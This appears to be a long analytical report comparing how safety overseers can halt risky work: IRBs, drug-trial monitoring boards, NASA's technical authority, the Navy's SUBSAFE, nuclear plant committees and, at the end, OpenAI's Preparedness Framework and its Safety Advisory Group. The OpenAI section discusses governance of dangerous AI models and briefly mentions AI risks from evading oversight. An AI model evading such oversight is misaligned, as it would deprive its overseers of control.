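Burman and colleagues (2003) found a similar pattern in two tuberculosis trials in *The Effects of Local Review on Informed Consent Documents from a Multicenter Clinical Trials Consortium*. The consent forms that local IRBs approved had a median of about 46 changes from the central versions, and roughly 85% of the changes did not affect the meaning.

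Every IRB in each comparison reviewed the same study, so the differences come from the IRBs, not the quality of the proposals. The results are good evidence that IRBs cause delay and disagree with one another, but much weaker evidence about whether they keep participants safe, because none of these studies was a dangerous proposal that an IRB should have stopped. The data also predate the single-IRB rule, which the government adopted partly to end this kind of duplication.

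Coast IRB, a commercial firm in Colorado, rejected one of the 356 proposals it reviewed over five years, according to figures presented at a 2009 congressional hearing. A low rejection rate proves little on its own, but GAO had also tested Coast.

### GAO's fake study

GAO's investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they based the device on a real product the FDA had withdrawn from the market. They wrote a deliberately vague plan for testing the device on people and sent it to three commercial IRBs. They dealt with all three by email or fax.

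Two of the IRBs asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One noticed a reference to animal tests and asked for the results. An employee there later called the proposal "junk", and a member of the other IRB called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast, considered the proposal "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously after minor edits. The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had cleared the device, which Coast could have disproved by searching a public database.

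The investigators also tested HHS by registering their fake IRB with it online. They advertised the IRB with the words "Fast Approval!" and received inquiries from five real companies besides the one that sent a study. HHS then accepted the fake device company's promise to follow the Common Rule, with the fake IRB as its reviewer. HHS officials told Kutz that they did not check whether such information was true.

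Three IRBs are too few to show how many would have approved the device, and the investigators chose these three partly because they asked for little initial paperwork. But unlike nearly all other evidence on IRBs, this test used a proposal that the investigators knew should be rejected. The three IRBs had the same formal authority and received the same proposal, so their different decisions must have come from how carefully they reviewed it. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast soon announced it would close.

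### Nobody has measured whether IRBs protect people

GAO reviewed the subject again in 2023 and found that HHS inspects few of the roughly 2,300 IRBs it oversees in the United States. One HHS agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year, so it would need more than 500 years to visit each IRB once. The FDA also inspects IRBs, but GAO found that neither agency had determined how many inspections were needed.

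Inspections check whether an IRB follows the rules, but an IRB can follow them and still miss a dangerous study. GAO also concluded that the two agencies had not assessed whether IRBs are effective, and a research group at the University of Pennsylvania cites this finding as a reason for its work on IRB quality. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) had found a similar gap in academic research. The 43 studies it covered mostly examined how IRBs work and how much they vary, with very little on whether participants were safer.

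GAO recommended that HHS bring experts together to look for ways to measure review boards' effectiveness, according to PRIM&R (2023), an association for people who work in research ethics. HHS's advisory committee on human research approved a response in October 2023 (SACHRP, 2023). The government has since terminated the committee, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The field still has no agreed measure of effectiveness.

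Part of the difficulty is that serious injuries in research are rare, and few risky studies escape review, so there is little to compare reviewed studies against. Submitting fake studies, as GAO did, avoids both problems. A larger test could use proposals with known flaws, some obvious and some subtle, sent to a random sample of IRBs. This would measure what IRBs catch, but not what researchers fix before review.

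### Data and safety monitoring boards

An IRB judges a trial mainly on its plan. Suppose the trial then gives a new heart drug to 5,000 people and a placebo to another 5,000. Some people in both groups will have heart attacks even if the drug is safe, so a doctor learns almost nothing about the drug's safety from one heart attack. Someone has to compare the rates of heart attacks in the two groups to see whether the drug is dangerous.

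In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) does not see how the treatment groups compare. If early results leaked, doctors might stop enrolling patients or treat them differently, which would spoil the trial. A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is a small group of outside experts who see the results by treatment group while the trial is running. Members usually include doctors and at least one statistician.

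The FDA guidance in force on DSMBs is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), which calls them data monitoring committees. The FDA published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but still lists the 2006 version as final. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (July 2026), from Advarra, a company that serves trial sponsors, confirmed that the draft was not in effect. Both FDA documents are recommendations. FDA rules require a DSMB only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

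A DSMB's formal position is weak. The sponsor normally picks its members, pays them and defines their task. The 2006 guidance therefore describes independence as a matter of degree, and advises against members who have other financial ties to the sponsor or who treat patients in the trial. The DSMB can recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or stop, but the FDA draft leaves the final decision on stopping to the sponsor.

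If a sponsor ignored such a recommendation, an IRB could suspend the study at the institutions it covers, and it may rely on information from a DSMB in doing so. But an IRB usually sees much less data than a DSMB, and it has to hear of the recommendation first. Researchers or sponsors are responsible for telling the IRB about significant new findings.

In November 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, proposed to extend its monitoring policy from clinical trials to all the clinical research it supports. Almost two-thirds of the clinical studies it supports are not trials, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Every study would need a monitoring plan, which NIH would have to approve before work with participants begins. The level of monitoring would depend on the study's risk, so many of the non-trial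 studies might never need a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB).

### How a stopping rule works

A DSMB that looks at the results repeatedly is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Statisticians often treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large only 5% of the time. But if a DSMB applies that standard at five evenly spaced reviews, a drug with no effect will appear to help or harm in at least one review in about 14% of trials. A stopping rule sets a stricter standard for early reviews to keep the overall error rate near 5%.

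In an invented trial, equal numbers of patients take a drug or a placebo, and the DSMB meets after 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 deaths. With *P* deaths on placebo and *D* on the drug, a simple score for the difference is

*z* = (*P* − *D*) / √(*P* + *D*)

If the data were tested only once, any score above 1.96 would be significant. The sponsor and the DSMB have instead agreed to use O'Brien–Fleming, a common scheme that requires a score of 4.56 at the first review and 2.04 at the last.

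| Deaths so far | On placebo | On the drug | Score | Score needed to stop for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 22 | 0.85 | 4.56 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 2.00 | 3.23 |
| 150 | 93 | 57 | 2.94 | 2.63 |

After 100 deaths, the drug looks effective and the result would be significant in a single test, but the data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) recommends that the trial continue. After 150 deaths, the score passes the limit for stopping, and the DSMB recommends ending the trial so that patients on placebo can have the drug.

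If the second review had instead found 60 deaths on the drug and 40 on placebo, the score would be −2.00. According to the FDA draft, stopping a trial for harm usually takes less evidence than stopping it for benefit. If this trial's limit for harm were −1.96, the DSMB would recommend stopping at once, even though a difference of the same size was too small to establish a benefit. Requiring less evidence of harm raises the chance of abandoning a good drug because of bad luck.

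These limits are guidelines, and the DSMB can depart from them. It might continue the study past a limit if the deaths were concentrated in a few patients who should never have enrolled, or stop it sooner if strokes were also rising.

### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, tested whether hormone pills protected older women against heart disease. One trial gave 16,608 women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Its monitors had specific plans to detect an increase in breast cancer, as the FDA draft mentions.

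In 2000 and 2001 the DSMB saw small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. It had participants told about the increases but let the trial continue because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still unclear. On 31 May 2002 it recommended stopping the trial because the breast cancer results had crossed the limit for harm and a combined index of serious outcomes also pointed to more harm than benefit. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the NIH agency in charge, agreed and announced on 9 July that the trial would stop about three years early.

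For every 10,000 women who took the pills for a year, there were about eight more cases of invasive breast cancer, seven more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more clots in the lungs. There were six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. No individual doctor could have noticed differences this small. Millions of women were taking similar pills at the time, and prescriptions fell sharply after the announcement.

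A sister trial of oestrogen alone had crossed no stopping limit by late 2003, and the DSMB advising its sponsor, NIH, was divided over whether to continue. NIH examined the results and ended the trial in early 2004, mainly because strokes had increased and there was no benefit to the heart.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine data

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The figure covered cases up to 17 February. The trial's data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) had seen later data, which suggested efficacy between 69% and 74%.

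The DSMB wrote to the company and government officials that it was concerned about the announcement. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another part of NIH, made the concern public within hours and warned that the company might have used outdated information. On 25 March AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis, with 190 cases instead of 141 and an efficacy of 76%.

The DSMB had no formal power over press releases, but AstraZeneca corrected its figure in three days. The reporting line helped, because the government had partly funded the trial and the allergy institute had appointed the DSMB, which also monitored other companies' vaccine trials. A DSMB that answered only to AstraZeneca could have complained to the company, but would have had no obvious official to write to.

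Critics thought the public rebuke, over what proved to be a difference of three percentage points, needlessly damaged confidence in a useful vaccine. In its defence, AstraZeneca had planned the interim analysis in advance. But the DSMB could not have known the final figure, and the company had left out less favourable results that already existed.

### Why sponsors usually follow the advice

Sponsors rarely reject a recommendation to stop in public, but nobody knows how often they do so in private. The main US trial registry has an optional field for whether a trial has a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), but no field for what the board recommended. Boards most often recommend continuing as planned, which is easy to follow, so a high overall acceptance rate can hide ignored recommendations to stop. For example, a sponsor that accepts 57 recommendations to continue and ignores three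 to stop has followed 95% of the advice.

The DSMB's influence probably comes mainly from its control of the data. A sponsor that has not seen the results can't easily argue with people who have. It can ask to see them, but then any later change to the trial looks suspect. The FDA guidance advises a DSMB to release only as much data as the sponsor needs for its decision. Both disputed cases fit this explanation. AstraZeneca's DSMB could challenge the 79% figure because it held newer results, and NIH reached its own decision about the oestrogen trial after examining the data itself.

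A DSMB usually has a written charter that sets out its procedures, and the trial's plan describes the stopping rule. A sponsor that agreed to a limit of 2.63 in January will find it awkward to call the same limit unreasonable in June. The charter probably doesn't have to be public to have this effect, since many stay private during the trial, but the FDA may ask to see one before the first analysis. Agreed rules cannot fully explain why trials stop, because the oestrogen trial stopped without crossing any limit.

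The FDA also gives companies a reason to comply. It can request the DSMB's minutes and data after the trial, and a sponsor must investigate whether a safety recommendation points to a side effect it has to report. A company that ignored a warning would have to explain itself to the agency whose approval it needs to sell the drug. This gives drug companies a strong incentive to follow the board's recommendations, but it can't explain the 2002 halt, because the government sponsor had nothing to sell.

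Liability gives a sponsor another reason to stop when the DSMB finds harm. If patients die after the sponsor has received a written warning, their families' lawyers will probably obtain that warning. This incentive is much weaker when a DSMB advises stopping because a drug works well or has no chance of working, and it does little to keep a trial going when the DSMB wants it to continue. In the early 2000s, the company sponsoring CONVINCE, a trial of a blood pressure drug in more than 16,000 patients, ended it two years early for commercial reasons.

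No study has compared otherwise similar trials with and without these features, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. If control of the data matters most, a company trying to reproduce a DSMB's influence would have to copy its charter and also keep the results from the company's own managers until the overseers had reviewed them.

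## How do safety review boards stop launches in spaceflight, submarines and nuclear power?

The power of safety engineers at NASA, in the US Navy and at nuclear plants depends largely on whose signature a launch needs and who settles disagreements. Unlike a drug trial's monitoring board, which sees results that the sponsor has not seen, these engineers rarely have test data that the managers they check lack, and the managers often have more. NASA's administrator, the head of the agency, can launch over the objections of its most senior safety officials. The Navy does not certify a submarine until three separate offices agree. Review committees at nuclear plants mostly give advice.

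### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The rockets' joints relied on rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas, and cold rubber is slow to seal a gap. The O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C) on the coldest launch so far, and forecasters expected the night to be well below freezing, so the engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather.

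NASA's Alabama-based booster managers challenged this advice on a conference call. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private. During the break, a senior executive told the company's head of engineering to think like a manager, and four managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision had never heard about the engineers' advice. The booster managers had settled the matter at their own level, and nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the call. At the Alabama centre, the head of safety and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. After earlier flights came back with damaged O-rings, the booster manager had also placed a formal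 restriction on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row, much as Lehman's executives did with their risk limits.

NASA responded by creating a safety office at headquarters, whose head reported directly to the administrator. But safety engineers at lower levels still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers tried to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam but said little. They relied on the programme for money and could not run detailed analyses of their own. The board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation,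 unlike the "silent safety" system that the Rogers Commission had described.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. One of them, Stephen Turcotte, told Flight International that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the list of duties reprinted by Spaceflight Now, only this authority would be able to waive a technical standard. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and it would be funded directly by headquarters. NASA notes that the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

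Another duty on the list was to decide what counts as an anomaly. This matters because whoever classifies an event largely determines whether anyone reviews it. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

### How NASA's technical authority works

Three officials now hold technical authority at NASA: the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. They delegate it to engineers, safety specialists and doctors at NASA's centres. Under its 2023 governance handbook, NASA appoints and funds all of them separately from the programmes they check. In an internal review, recorded in its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), NASA considered whether they still needed independent funding and kept the existing model.

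Each technical authority is responsible for a set of standards. Suppose a programme wants to fly a spacecraft with a valve that leaks more than the engineering standard allows.

1. The programme manager asks the engineer who holds technical authority for a waiver, and the engineer refuses. Under the older rules explained in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, this refusal binds the programme unless the manager seeks a review at a higher level.

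2. The manager can replace the valve or contest the refusal. If the manager contests it, the dispute moves up one level on both sides, so that the engineer's superior faces the manager's superior.

3. If these two cannot agree either, the dispute moves up again. The separate lines of authority meet at the administrator, as NASA describes them, and the administrator decides.

When people's lives are at risk, the technical authorities must agree that the remaining risk is acceptable, the astronauts or their representatives must consent to it, and the responsible manager must formally accept it.

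Someone without technical authority can also file Formal Dissent. Under NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), they must first consult colleagues and document the issue. The dissent can go as far as the administrator, and managers may not suppress it or retaliate.

Below the administrator, technical authority is close to an approval right, because a programme manager who wants an exception cannot treat silence as approval, but for the administrator it is only advice. NASA's management councils work similarly, in that the chair of each council is its only decision-maker and may choose whether to consult the other members, who are advisers.

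### The "no-go" votes on STS-121

This arrangement had its most public test in June 2006, at the flight readiness review, the formal meeting before a launch, for the shuttle Discovery's STS-121 mission. It was to be the second shuttle flight since the Columbia accident, and foam could still break off the ice/frost ramps, which covered brackets on the outside of the fuel tank. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both voted against flying until NASA had redesigned the ramps.

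Both men still had to sign the certificate of flight readiness. They crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote their objections by hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he did not intend to appeal.

His reason was that if foam damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could wait aboard the International Space Station for another one. "We felt that the risk was to the vehicle and not the crew," Scolese told reporters, according to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*. In a joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said they believed the crew could return safely.

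Another reason was that O'Connor thought it acceptable for the administrator, Michael Griffin, to decide to fly in this condition with a full understanding of the problem, but unacceptable for the shuttle programme to do so. Griffin had already heard the argument and accepted the risk, so an appeal would have gone to the man who had just made the decision. According to Spaceflight Now, O'Connor told reporters that he saw no reason to resign or to "lie down in the flame trench".

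Griffin defended the launch in public, saying, "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation" (*NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*). He also worried that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into the last years before the shuttle's planned 2010 retirement, when the pressure to launch would be worse. Discovery took off on 4 July and returned safely.

The safe landing is weak evidence about who was right, because even if the chance of losing the shuttle was one in 50, it would still return safely 98% of the time. The episode is better evidence about the reporting line. In 1986 the officials who approved the launch did not know that engineers had objected, whereas in 2006 the administrator knew who objected and why, and had to overrule them in writing and explain his decision to the press. The overseers still did not stop the launch, and they probably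 gave way more easily because the crew had somewhere to wait for rescue.

### Starliner's return without its crew

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing over whether Starliner could safely bring the two astronauts home.

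In early August, Boeing said it was confident in its Starliner capsule. Engineers knew that a Teflon part was swelling in the heat and blocking fuel flow, but could not predict how much use of the thrusters would cause another failure. On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. Officials called the decision unanimous and played down reports of bitter arguments. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) quotes Steve Stich, manager of the commercial crew programme, as saying, "I wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting."

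NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, gives a different picture. Investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers, and one of them said, "There was yelling in meetings." Several people said that NASA staff had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Others felt that managers in the programme and at Boeing were lobbying for the spacecraft, which discouraged dissent. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill", according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

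The burden of proof matters a great deal when the data are poor. Neither side could establish much about Starliner's thrusters. Requiring the doubters to prove danger would therefore favour flying the crew home in Starliner, while requiring the programme to prove safety would favour using another spacecraft, which NASA eventually chose.

A thruster in the crew module also failed during the empty capsule's return. NASA officials said afterwards that a backup had worked and that none of the faults would have endangered a crew. The 2026 report agrees about the backup, but says that anyone aboard would have died if it had failed too. The decision to return the capsule without a crew therefore looks sound, and it would have been sound even if every thruster had worked.

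The technical authorities' contribution is harder to judge. Ten days before the decision, officials said that nobody had filed a formal dissent because there was not yet a decision to dissent from. Refusal was also easier because a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home.

The same overseers had let Starliner launch. Thrusters had failed on both of its earlier uncrewed test flights, and tests before 2019 had shown that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. One root cause in the 2026 report is a culture of accepting more danger in order to have two companies that could carry astronauts. NASA conceded that this goal had influenced engineering decisions. If the wish for a second spacecraft affected everyone, separate funding could not fully protect the engineers from its influence.

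NASA also did not formally classify the thruster failures as a mishap or a serious close call at the time. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, argued that a prompt classification would have made it much clearer who was to decide on the crew's return. According to NASA, it made the classification in February 2026, about 20 months late, and the panel has recommended that it require timely declarations.

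Jared Isaacman, who presented the report, became NASA administrator in December 2025. His remarks call for some caution because he had flown twice on the capsule made by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor, and the failures he condemned happened under his predecessors. However, the investigators finished their report in November, before he took office. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that Starliner's next flight, which will carry only cargo, still had no firm date in June 2026.

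### The 2026 change to NASA's reporting lines

In May 2026 Isaacman changed the reporting line again. Until then, the directorates that run NASA's missions and the technical authorities answered to the associate administrator, the agency's top career official. The directorates now report directly to the administrator, and the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, has also become chief engineer. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) argues that an associate administrator who no longer runs the missions can give more objective advice, in keeping with the Columbia inquiry.

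That argument is reasonable, since the chief engineer now outranks almost everyone who might want to ignore him. But the change also removes a level of appeal, because an engineer who disagreed with the chief engineer could previously appeal to the associate administrator, who is now the same person. Under the 2023 handbook, the associate administrator also runs the agency when the administrator and deputy are both away, and chairs the council that approves programmes' plans. Unless NASA changes those rules, its chief engineer could end up ruling on his own objection.

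Isaacman also asked for recommendations within 60 days on how to strengthen the technical authorities while keeping them independent. One idea was to add a fourth authority for the people who operate missions. He wanted the associate administrator to empower these overseers "with a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals with rigorous impatience", which seems at odds with a job that sometimes requires them to wait.

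### SUBSAFE and the Navy's three signatures

The US submarine Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not then surface. Inspectors at the shipyard had earlier tested a sample of similar joints and found that about 14% were substandard.

The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, before the end of that year. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, then the official responsible for the programme's technical requirements, explained it to a congressional committee nine months after the loss of Columbia (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

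Three offices share the decision to certify a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for building or repairing it on time and within budget. The technical authority sets the standards and decides which solutions are acceptable, and the manager can choose only among those. Safety and quality staff check the work against the standards, and they require physical evidence, such as test results and inspection records, rather than an engineer's opinion.

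If any of the three withholds agreement, the submarine does not get its certificate. A dispute can go up the chain of command, but the programme manager cannot settle it alone. The certificate also depends on later inspections. If a crew or shipyard misses one, the Navy can restrict how deep the submarine may dive rather than keep it in port.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost only one since, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and had not been fully SUBSAFE certified. No certified submarine has ever sunk. In 2005 the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, which tore open its bow and killed one sailor, but it surfaced and sailed back to port.

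This is an impressive record, but comparing it with the years before 1963 overstates the programme's effect. Many of the early losses involved primitive vessels. In the about 18 years between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines: one after a battery explosion, one in a collision, and the Thresher. Only the Thresher's loss was clearly the kind that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent.

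If such losses happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*)

At one loss every 18 years, the Navy would have had only about a 4% chance of going the next 60 years without another. But that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one sinking. If the true rate was one every 50 years, the chance of 60 years without a loss was about 30%, even without SUBSAFE. The Navy also improved its submarine designs and crew training in those years, and it never kept a comparison group of uncertified vessels.

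The better argument for SUBSAFE is that it requires evidence before a dive and directly addresses the faults that probably sank the Thresher. Nobody can tell from the record how much of the benefit comes from the three signatures and how much from stricter standards for welds and pipes.

NASA and the Navy had begun to exchange ideas on safety assurance before Columbia was lost, according to NASA (2004), and the accident investigators later cited the Navy's SUBSAFE program as a model. NASA copied the Navy's separate technical authority but kept the administrator's power to decide alone.

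### Review committees at nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant typically has two review committees. The first consists of the plant's own department heads, who review safety problems, changes to procedures and equipment, and often the plan to restart the reactor after repairs. The second includes people from outside the plant, meets less often and reports to a senior executive of the company.

The plant committee usually advises the plant manager. Under the standard licence terms that many plants adopted, the manager could overrule the committee, which then had to notify a company vice-president and the second committee in writing within 24 hours. This sensible rule takes little effort to follow, and it lets the manager act quickly while making disagreements hard to hide.

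A separate federal rule protects quality assurance staff, who check that work on safety equipment meets the required standards. Appendix B to part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules requires them to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (quoted in a presentation, NRC 2009). The same wording was in force in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy. The rule does not specify the level of management or give these staff a veto over running the reactor.

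Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, was subject to this rule when it came close to a serious accident. In March 2002 workers found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of its reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches (15 cm) of steel. Only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch (1 cm) thick still held back the high-pressure water, and it was never designed to do so.

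Warning signs had appeared for years, including rust-coloured deposits that workers saw on the lid during a shutdown in 2000 and filters elsewhere in the building that kept clogging with rust and dried acid. Managers had repeatedly put off a modification, first proposed in 1990, that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that regulators required.

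Its quality staff did not catch the problem either. In their audit after the 2000 shutdown, they praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning the lid, although the engineers had left some deposits in place. Independence from cost and schedule pressures helps little if auditors do not inspect the work themselves or if they accept the word of the people under review.

The outside regulator also hesitated. In 2001 the commission asked plants with similar reactors to check for cracked nozzles by the end of the year. When the company that ran Davis-Besse wanted more time, the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general found that the staff did so in large part to limit the company's financial losses. Appendix B's protections against cost pressure cover only a plant's quality staff, not the regulator.

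Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced many of its managers and appointed a vice-president for oversight, who reported to the head of its nuclear business and also had access to a committee of its board. The new post gave future auditors somewhere to take warnings, but it could not help if they missed the problem.

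## Who can stop a release at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision to release a model, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the release. The SSC is a committee of directors on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The staff who review models for severe risks form the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which cannot stop a release. It advises the chief executive, much as a nuclear plant's review committee advises the plant manager.

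### A model's path through the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on risks of severe harm, meaning harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities of AI models: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

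Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High threshold.

1. Deciding whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. SAG decides unclear cases, which makes it harder for developers to pass off a major change as a minor one. But someone has to bring the case to SAG first.

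2. The capabilities report. Staff run automated tests on the model and send SAG the results. SAG judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts.

3. The safeguards report. Staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that these work and the risk that remains. SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Under the framework it should try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

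4. The decision. SAG's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release the model and may accept the remaining risk.

5. Review by directors. The SSC can review the decision and demand reports from management, and the board may reverse it. The framework does not require a release to wait for this review.

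SAG is an advisory body and is in a weak position if management disagrees with it. Under Appendix B of the framework, management appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Management can also decide without SAG's participation. OpenAI says SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster", meaning that it can't block a release by never finishing its review.

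There is a reasonable case for the filibuster rule, since a group that could delay forever might hold up an urgent fix. But OpenAI could have avoided that problem by giving SAG a veto for a fixed period, like the US regulator's 30-day window for blocking a drug trial.

NASA's administrator can also overrule safety officials, but those officials have separate funding and put their objections on the launch certificate. SAG's members, by contrast, are company leaders whom the chief executive appoints. OpenAI promises to document SAG's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so an override would be hard to hide from employees who ask. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but the framework does not explicitly require it to disclose that SAG objected.

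Management also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from SAG. It may relax the required safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Lehman's executives faced no such conditions when they raised the bank's risk limits as it took on more risk.

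SAG's advice also depends on the staff who test the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Neither account suggests that SAG has been disbanded.

### Which version is in force?

The April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be in force. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no date. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), a news story from the same day, described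 the revision as still planned.

OpenAI then classified Astra as Critical under its existing Preparedness Framework on 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, but does not appear to have issued a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

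This delay matters because the 2025 text has no detailed standard for Critical models. It calls for OpenAI to stop developing them further until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused some training in August and described new security and monitoring measures. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the company was improvising these safeguards when it already needed them. Under Appendix B, the chief executive also decides, with SAG's advice, whether such safeguards are good enough, unless the directors step in.

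### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in the announcement as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
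|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| SAG's role | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, then advises management | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk |
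| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers agents that are a substantial advance in capability | Covers them "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

Not For Private Gain calls the second framework a "watered-down version" of the first. That is fair for SAG, which has few specific duties in the second framework. SAG can propose changes to the framework, and outside experts may help it assess a release, but the framework does not assign SAG to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For details of who decides, it refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, so SAG's advisory role continues. It is less clear how far that reference makes the appendix legally binding.

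The criticism is less fair about the range of risks covered. The new framework applies to much smaller disasters, and it includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI left out of the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available. The coalition treats this as a firm commitment and contrasts it with a mere option in the newer document.

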